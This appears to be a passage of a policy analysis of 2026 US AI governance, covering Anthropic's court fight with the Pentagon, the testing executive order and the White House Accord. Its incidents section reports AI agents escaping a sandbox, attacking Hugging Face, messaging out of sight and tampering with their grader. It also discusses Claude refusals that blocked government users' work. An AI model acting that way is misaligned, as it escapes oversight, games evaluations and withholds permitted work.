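Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied it a fair process. She also found that Hegseth had no power to cut the company off from contractors' unrelated business. The department was free to choose another supplier. Fortune (2026) reported that Lin had written in March that the department "could just stop using Claude" if the chain of command was the concern.

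The government's explanation also changed during the case. In a statement dated March 17, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim and wrote about the risk from future updates. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, and was left with its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

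In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit appeals court reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and that these refusals had already stopped government users from doing work they wanted done. In his view, this was enough to count as manipulating the product, even if the company had "noble intentions".

The refusals are weaker evidence than they sound. In the best-documented case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

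Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Trump appointed both judges in the majority, and George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson.

Her worry extends beyond Anthropic. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading of "manipulate" could cover all of them. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* notes that officials could now use the law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs.

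Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, opposed the request and cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The institute was relying on the kind of warnings that Sacks had dismissed as fear-mongering.

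The government filed its own opposition on November 18. Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending then.

### How the rivals fared

In summer 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI received Pentagon agreements with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, followed by ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The Pentagon has not designated any of these three companies as a supply chain risk.

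OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of Hegseth's post. Altman said the deal ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, which sounds a lot like Anthropic's two limits. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI accepted use for "all lawful purposes" and tied its limits largely to existing law. After criticism, it added clearer wording on surveillance. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a staff memo that soon leaked, but he was describing a competitor that had just taken his company's place.

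Anthropic lost business, though less than it feared. More than a hundred corporate customers raised concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. 1789 Capital, an investment firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., dropped a planned investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic told Lin that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Her injunction prevented most of that loss, and in November the company held the largest initial public offering on record. A $200 million contract mattered little to a company of that size, but a start-up that depended on defence work could hardly have afforded to refuse.

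Many of Anthropic's competitors and opponents took its side in court. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting it. Trade groups including CCIA, which had campaigned against state AI laws, also filed in support, as did Dean Ball, who had drafted most of Trump's AI Action Plan. The appeals court lists only one outside brief for the department at that stage, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a company that keeps control over lawful military uses leaves commanders uncertain.

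### Punishment or contract dispute?

The administration passed up several earlier chances to punish Anthropic, which suggests that it was not simply retaliating against a political opponent. Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium in spring 2025, and the department still awarded it the $200 million agreement that July. Negotiations continued after Sacks's attack in October and after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons in democracies. Katsas relied on this history to conclude that the "nub of this dispute was contractual", as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

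But a customer who cannot agree on terms with a supplier normally switches to another, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch. The Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency also stopped using Claude, though neither needs autonomous weapons. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked the company's "effective altruism" and "Silicon Valley ideology", which have no bearing on whether software is safe to use.

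The judges disagree about whether a quiet refusal would have had the same result. Lin thought it would not have, because officials first raised the supply chain risk after the argument had reached the press. Katsas could point to the ultimatum, in which Hegseth told Anthropic to accept the clause but did not tell it to stop talking. The ultimatum and the "very close" email suggest a third explanation, that Hegseth used a security power mainly as leverage in a negotiation. Hostility to Anthropic's politics probably made the penalty much broader than the contract required.

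There is little sign that Anthropic's commercial rivals or the investors around Trump arranged any of this. In Lin's account of the facts, Trump, Hegseth and Michael made the decisions, and Sacks does not appear. Greg Brockman's $25 million gift to MAGA Inc. may have helped OpenAI, but OpenAI also accepted the clause that Anthropic refused, which is enough to explain why it got the deal.

The government kept working with a company it called a security threat, and neither punishment nor a contract dispute explains why. The military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. On April 17 Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it around then. On September 29, four days after the appeals court ruled for the department, Amodei joined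 Trump's White House lunch and Anthropic signed the Accord. By then he was also calling for slower AI development.

Officials seem to have wanted different things from Anthropic, and some of them needed its technology. The Pentagon, at least, has not softened its position, and says it stopped using Anthropic's products in September. On November 20, the day after the company's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that its products were "definitely supply chain risks", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development, although RedState, which generally supports the administration, reports that the company had permitted it. Steve Bannon complained about the timing, because Anthropic's share price was falling that morning.

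## Who changed the 2026 order on testing AI models before release?

In April 2026, a few weeks after suing the Pentagon, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself. The model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's maker, in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic shared it only with selected organisations so they could fix their software before criminals got similar tools.

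Mythos led some officials to reconsider the administration's opposition to oversight. Bessent, the treasury secretary, feared that AI-led cyberattacks could severely disrupt the banking system, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Around the end of April, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, met technology companies and trade groups to discuss models like Mythos. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test the models that federal, state and local governments use.

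Companies were already letting the government test their models voluntarily. On May 5, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, access to models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements, so every major American laboratory was now taking part. CAISI had just changed directors after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, spent four days in the job. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the post.

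### The May draft

Tom's Hardware cites reports that an early draft of the order would have made the review mandatory. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, recalls that some officials publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines before companies can sell them. By mid-May, after weeks of talks with the industry, the review was voluntary. If the reports about the early draft are right, the largest change to the order came before any of the well-known phone calls, and nobody has shown who was responsible for it.

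Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the draft Trump was due to sign. A developer could ask the government whether a new model counted as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, would decide using classified tests of the model's hacking ability. The developer could then give the government access for up to 90 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the company and the government would choose together. The draft stated that nothing in the section on model testing authorised a mandatory licensing or permit requirement. Most of the rest of the draft told agencies to strengthen their own computer systems.

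The draft did not cover what officials should do if they found a model dangerous. The day before the planned signing, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the White House was leaving that question for later.

In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), two law scholars who supported the order, called it about as modest as a federal intervention on frontier AI could be. But they thought 90 days was a real burden for a company in a fast race, and they doubted that CAISI had the staff to keep up. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology, had pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. With a 90-day window, testers might have had all six to test at once.

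OpenAI supported the outline of the order. Its top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company wanted to innovate "in concert with the government". Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives wanted Trump to go further and make testing mandatory. According to The Daily Beast, a senior White House official told Politico that all the companies had agreed to abide by the draft.

The companies had not agreed on everything, though. Three people told Politico that industry officials had asked the White House to cut the 90 days to 14 (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026, *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*). They did not name the companies. One person said industry officials also wanted intelligence agencies to lead the reviews. The NSA's role in the draft gave them much of that.

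### How the signing fell through

Sacks had left his White House job in March. Early in the week of May 18, Michael Kratsios, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House staff secretary Will Scharf briefed him on the draft. He told them he could live with it but pushed for a shorter review period, according to a Washington Post report that another outlet carried as *Silicon override* (2026).

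On Tuesday, May 19, industry officials received a summary of the order. On Wednesday the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. That night, Sacks began telling officials that the voluntary review might one day become mandatory.

On Thursday morning he phoned Trump, "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included", a senior White House official told Politico. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their way to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He also said it "could have been a blocker".

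The Post's sources gave the fullest account of the argument between Sacks and the officials who had written the draft:

- Sacks said that companies might in practice need the government's permission to release a model. The officials had already ruled out licensing in the text.
- He said that reviews could delay small updates. The officials replied that 90 days was a maximum and that minor updates would not have to wait.
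- He said that a future administration could abuse the system. The officials replied that this order would not bind a future administration anyway.

The officials' last reply is good, since a future president could order mandatory testing whether or not Trump had signed anything. But Sacks also had a point, because a review is easier to make mandatory when the tests, the staff and the agreements with companies already exist.

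#### What did Musk and Zuckerberg do?

Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump around the time of the cancellation, but accounts differ on whether they spoke before or after he decided. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that they and Sacks spoke to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor reported that all three persuaded the White House to drop the order, with help from sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in Vance's office.

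Musk called the story false and wrote that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign". He added that he still didn't know what was in the order. Meta also said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards, according to *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, an AFP report in Gulf News.

The Post opened its article by saying that last-minute calls with industry leaders had helped persuade Trump to postpone the order. But later in the article, a source put Musk's and Zuckerberg's calls on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had told reporters about the postponement that morning. This timing fits the denials better than it fits the article's opening. The same source said Trump told his staff after the calls that the order could not go forward, so Musk and Zuckerberg may have strengthened a decision he had already made. Both men had an interest in denying a larger role, and so far neither they nor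 the White House have released call records.

Other explanations don't depend on them. Four people told Politico that the delay was partly because several chief executives could not come at short notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had planned to send more junior people, which would have made the photograph less impressive. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was something "doomers wanted".

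| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Trump disliked the draft and postponed it | His own words to reporters | On the record |
| Sacks had said he could accept the draft | Unnamed officials, to Politico and the Post | Unconfirmed, but the two accounts agree |
| Sacks's call led Trump to cancel | Unnamed officials; chief of staff Susie Wiles, as others recounted her words to the Journal | Unconfirmed, but several accounts agree |
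| Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump | Musk and Meta confirm it | On the record |
| They spoke to him before he decided | Unnamed sources, to Axios and Semafor | Disputed by Musk and Meta |
| The chief executives' absence mattered | Four unnamed people, to Politico | Unconfirmed |

Some of the unnamed officials had worked on the order and had a motive to blame an outsider for its failure. Sacks did not respond to Politico's request for comment. Still, the reports are much more consistent about his role than about Musk's or Zuckerberg's.

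### The order Trump signed

The cancellation surprised Wiles and Bessent and left them unhappy, according to the Journal. They worked with Cairncross to revive the order. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, officials worked through the weekend of May 30 to prepare for a White House meeting on Monday, June 1, which Sacks joined by phone. Trump approved a revised order that night and signed it privately on June 2 as Executive Order 14409.

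Companies also helped bring the order back. WIRED's sources say executives at several of the largest AI firms told officials that their models were getting more powerful, so the White House couldn't put off an order forever. Trump agreed once he thought enough of the industry would accept 30 days. Anthropic publicly welcomed the result.

The table compares the May draft with the text that Trump signed, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

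| Subject | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access to a covered model | Up to 90 days before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Commerce Department's role | Agencies consult the director of NIST | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST |
| Who decides which models are covered | NSA director, using classified tests | Same |
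| Who chooses the trusted partners | Developers and the government together | Same |
| Licensing | Section on reviews authorises none | Same |
| Finding and fixing software flaws | New clearinghouse, with the Treasury in the lead | Same |
| Federal computer systems | Stronger defences, mostly within 30 days | Same |
| Criminals who hack with AI | Priority for prosecutors | Same |

The other differences are minor wording changes. Trump kept the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse, even though an industry source had complained to Axios that the department had no obvious expertise in this work.

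The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, although many news reports said they were counted from public release. If a company gave those partners a few weeks to repair their systems before releasing the model publicly, the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

Sean Cooksey, Vance's former counsel, now at the lobbying firm BGR (2026), called the shorter window a "minor win" for the industry and Sacks, but thought Sacks had "lost the war" because Trump had signed practically the same document anyway. He seems right about the text. Trump put off signing on May 21 because he thought parts of the order could hold back American AI, but he signed nearly the same text 12 days later. His chief of staff and treasury secretary wanted the order, and so did some of the companies it covered. Sacks caused the delay and probably helped to shorten the review, although he and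 other people in the industry had been asking for that before his call. The shorter review helps companies, since 90 days would have used up nearly all of the American lead over China on the shortest estimate.

### Intervening before there was a framework

Agencies had until August 1 to write the detailed framework for reviews. Before they finished, the administration intervened in the release of two companies' models.

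On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely that week. The company could comply only by switching off both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials later worked with Anthropic on stronger security before the models became available again.

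Less than two weeks later, the National Cyber Director's office and Kratsios's science office asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. The Information reported that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

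CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, about two weeks after the limited release. Altman told CNBC that day that his company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials including Lutnick and Bessent, Fortune (2026) reported. He did not specify the changes.

When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a "green light", a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

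### A rulebook the public cannot read

The White House said it finished the framework on time, but it has not published the document. On August 4, officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft. The June order classifies tests of hacking ability, but the framework itself is unclassified. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said the administration was not going to "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified.

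Outsiders therefore know about the framework from people at those meetings. They told Axios, for a second *Scoop* (2026), that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose risks to national security, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". If that is accurate, officials have more discretion than the order suggests, because Trump had told the NSA to set a threshold for hacking ability alone.

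During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, and "employees would be limited" from accessing it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took this to mean the developer's own staff. That limit would make a review more burdensome for the company, because companies normally use a new model in their own research before selling it. It would also improve safety by reducing the danger from unreleased models, which a test before public release can miss. OpenAI's agents, for example, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, partly with an unreleased model.

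The framework does not cover open models, so their developers avoid the delay, but some worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The open models that most worry US officials are Chinese, and their makers probably would not give them to the NSA even if the framework covered them.

### Do agencies now control release dates?

In August, after the order, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute made much the same complaint as Sacks, calling the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that could be more burdensome than Biden's. Altman's description of customer-by-customer approval and the changes OpenAI made support him, because a company that must satisfy officials before it sells a product to the public is in practice asking for permission.

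But the June order did not give officials that power. They asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 before the framework existed, and Anthropic described the June 12 directive as an export control. The administration could have made the request and issued the directive even if Trump had never signed the order. In the spring, it had already opposed Anthropic's plan to share Mythos with about 70 more organisations. Frazier and Rozenshtein predicted in May that cancelling the order would not stop officials from intervening, and would leave them to make demands case by case without stable rules. They cited Dean Ball, who calls such arrangements "opaque and essentially lawless".

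It is unclear whether OpenAI had a real choice. It would have noticed that officials had forced a rival's two best models off the market less than two weeks earlier. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before then. OpenAI had also supported the May draft, so it may have been fairly willing, although Altman said this arrangement was not its "preferred long term model".

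The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes a slower way for a voluntary scheme to become compulsory. If most large developers take part, customers and investors may come to see a review as the normal standard of care, and a company that refuses will look careless. The firm also notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered, because the criteria are classified. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that officials could use their say over trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives this concern some basis, though there is no public evidence that officials have done so under the framework.

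Publishing the framework would partly address each complaint, because companies could see what officials may ask for and the public could see whether the testing is serious. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules than Thierer does, also objected to the secrecy: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Representative Lori Trahan argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

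In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. CAISI's joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 still came out in July.

In early September Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its new Astra model for review and that the process had been "productive". According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials asked for changes to Astra or whether the review delayed its release.

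## Did the AI incidents of 2026 change the administration's position?

Officials revived the June order on testing largely because they feared what attackers could do with models like Mythos. Over the summer, AI companies disclosed that their own models had been breaking into other organisations' computers without being told to. By September, the heads of several leading companies were calling for slower development. Trump called the fear of catastrophe a hoax, and two weeks later he signed a safety agreement with six companies.

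### The incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026), about 1,200 AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision, escaped from the isolated system meant to contain them. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to tamper with the system grading them. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model.

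OpenAI paused part of its training and its work on Astra, its next model. Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and said companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

Anthropic then disclosed four similar cases, in which Claude models got into outside systems during tests, and Meta disclosed one (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In September, OpenAI said its models had unexpectedly interacted with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau but had seen only public information (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

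### The calls to slow down

On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that ever became necessary. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. He called for companies to coordinate and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models, according to Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

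Coxon's post drew more than 125 million views. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left before he owned any of its shares, so he had nothing to gain from raising its value. But he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He worried that companies would cut corners as the race got closer. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI do what its developers intend, publicly agreed with him. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, though he thought the risk from present models was low.

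Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was starting to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown that a group of agents could pursue a target nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, describes his three steps:

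1. Companies give outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, to check safety practices and report incidents.
2. AI companies in democratic countries coordinate with one another.
3. Countries coordinate globally, perhaps with a "speed limit" on how fast AI may improve itself.

Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators at once, and Altman promised the same. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details needed work. Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models, and Anthropic released a stronger one, Claude Fable 5.2, later that autumn.

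Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially to go public, and some critics thought the two chief executives were trying to impress investors and voters. Warning that a company's own product could destroy the internet is an unlikely way to attract investors, and share prices fell on the Monday after the essay. But a joint slowdown would also help the leading companies keep their lead, so both their commercial interest and their stated fear give them reason to support one.

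### What Sacks and Trump said

Sacks replied in a September 13 post, which Townhall's sympathetic *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes at length. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down, saying they didn't need the government's permission because they led the field. He opposed suspending antitrust law for them, which he said would let them form a cartel. He also opposed replacing product liability law, which lets people sue over harm from defective products, with a government approval process. He thought fear of lawsuits and customers' dislike of unpredictable models already gave both companies a reason to be careful.

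The companies' behaviour partly supports Sacks. OpenAI paused its training in July without a regulator's order, and in late September it delayed a model over safety concerns. Sacks also had grounds to suspect that companies would use regulation as a legal shield, because OpenAI had asked the White House in 2025 to protect companies that joined voluntary testing.

Sacks's position on antitrust is harder to defend. He wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for the companies "to agree not to build it", but he opposed the waiver that would have made such an agreement legally safe. A company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a rival that doesn't, so each has a reason to wait for the others. An agreement would solve that problem, but Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat it as a deal between competitors to restrict output, which the Sherman Act,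 the main antitrust law, may forbid. An existing statute that protects joint research would protect them only partly, so Amodei asked for a waiver to let the companies discuss limits (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

A broad waiver is risky because companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop models could also find ways to keep out competitors. A narrow one, limited to safety tests and supervised by the government, would carry less of that risk. By October the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about an exemption, and the administration had called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

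Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* reports that Trump wrote six posts about AI on September 14, comparing fears of it with the investigation into his campaign's links to Russia and with warnings about climate change. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* quotes a post in which he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks said the leaders wanted regulation because they would profit from it. The two men were describing different threats, though regulation could have either effect, since a mild rule could protect the largest companies and a severe one could ruin them.

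Trump would also lose money if AI companies' shares fell sharply. The New Republic reports that his 2026 financial disclosures show purchases of millions of dollars' worth of technology shares, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet. His enthusiasm for AI predates those purchases, so they do not explain it.

A week later he left some room for enforcement, writing that he would "only encourage" AI but that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to", according to Townhall's *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (2026). This is close to Sacks's position that existing law should deal with harm, without new safety rules.

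### Can liability do the job?

A court can award damages only after someone has suffered harm. That works fairly well for a faulty appliance, because the maker can pay for the damage and fix the next model. It works badly for the disaster Amodei described, because a company might be unable to pay hundreds of billions of dollars, and payment can't undo deaths.

Liability has some effect before an accident, because companies try to avoid being sued. But OpenAI was already open to lawsuits in July, and that did not keep its agents contained. A company in a close race may also accept a small chance of an enormous lawsuit to avoid falling behind.

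It is also unclear who would be responsible. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm their products cause. He reasoned that if a person tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. This analogy does not fit the Hugging Face attack well, because OpenAI never told its agents to attack Hugging Face.

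Clearer liability law would help. From December 9, 2026, the European Union will treat software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person will have to show that the software was defective, but not that its maker was careless (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). These rules will apply alongside the AI Act. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. States could settle the question, but the threat to their broadband funding discourages them, as it did in Missouri.

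### The Accord

On September 29, at the White House lunch for technology executives, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the 308-word White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of AMD, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and two executives from Palantir attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

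The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promised four "layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from hacking into systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that problems are fixed
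- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor

The companies also agreed to meet to set safety standards and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. The Accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing".

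The table compares it with the promises companies made to Biden in 2023.

| Subject | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 at first, 15 by September 2023 | 6 |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Before release, partly by independent experts | Monitoring during training and use |
| Models that hack by themselves | No specific promise | Controls to prevent it |
| Outside checks | Experts test the models | An auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
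| Internal teams | General promise to support safety teams | A team that checks the controls |
| Company boards | Nothing | Independent committee on each board |
| Sharing information | With governments and other companies | Meetings between companies on standards |
| Security of model weights | Protection for unreleased weights | Nothing |
| Reports of flaws by outsiders | A way for people to report them | Nothing |
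| Labels for AI-generated content | Yes | Nothing |
| Public reports on each system | Yes | Nothing |
| Research on harms such as bias | Yes | Nothing |
| AI for problems such as cancer | Yes | Nothing |
| Penalties | None | None |

Five of the six companies had made the 2023 commitments. Musk's company is the exception, and its promise of outside audits is a real gain. The 2026 text is also stronger on oversight inside companies and directly addresses the kind of incident that happened in July. The companies promised Trump outside audits, which legislators had dropped from the California and New York laws.

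The public gets less information than it did in 2023. A company can fully comply with the Accord without telling anyone outside what its auditor found. It also chooses the auditor, because the signatories did not agree on a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Sacks had attacked the nonprofit evaluator METR as too close to Anthropic's investors and staff. If that concern is valid, it also applies to auditors the companies choose themselves.

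Board committees may not be very independent either. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who displease him. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, warned that internal teams and hired evaluators can both come under pressure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. Nine days after the signing, three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them and that "fear and unclear rules" were holding back safety work. OpenAI said they had broken its policies on sensitive information, but safety staff at other companies will have noticed the dismissals either way.

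### The Force and the trade commission

At the lunch, Trump said he was considering a 10-member committee to oversee AI safety. Five days later he instead announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Clayton. Its stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI. Its members include Vance and Bessent, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

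The members have disagreed about oversight. Bessent helped rescue the June testing order, while Vance has rejected tighter government controls. The group will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its report is due around February 1, 2027. The group has no announced power to make rules.

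The Federal Trade Commission could do more, because it can enforce the law against unfair and deceptive business practices. On September 30 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. A person with knowledge of the inquiry said the commission planned to demand documents and seek testimony from top executives, according to The Indian Express. The commission has not said whether it has found any violations.

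According to the same person, the commission began this investigation before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, although the later disclosures seem to have sped it up. The commission had also investigated OpenAI in 2023, under Biden. Still, an active inquiry into leading developers is a change from the AI Action Plan, in which the White House wanted the commission to ease off.

The commission might also be able to enforce parts of the Accord, because a company that publicly promises an independent audit and never has one could be misleading its customers. The commission would have to prove that the company misled them, and Ferguson, who would decide whether to bring the case, also sits on the Super Intelligence Force.

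### The December dates

The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies. CNA (2026) lists the dates that the White House announced:

| Date | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor whether models get into systems unexpectedly |
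| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have a board committee review compliance with the Accord |

These dates make the Accord easier to check. By the new year, outsiders will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. But the companies only "aim" to hold the board review, and the White House announced no consequence for a company that misses a date. The companies will also set the minimum standards themselves, so they could meet the January deadline with weak ones.

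### Has policy changed?

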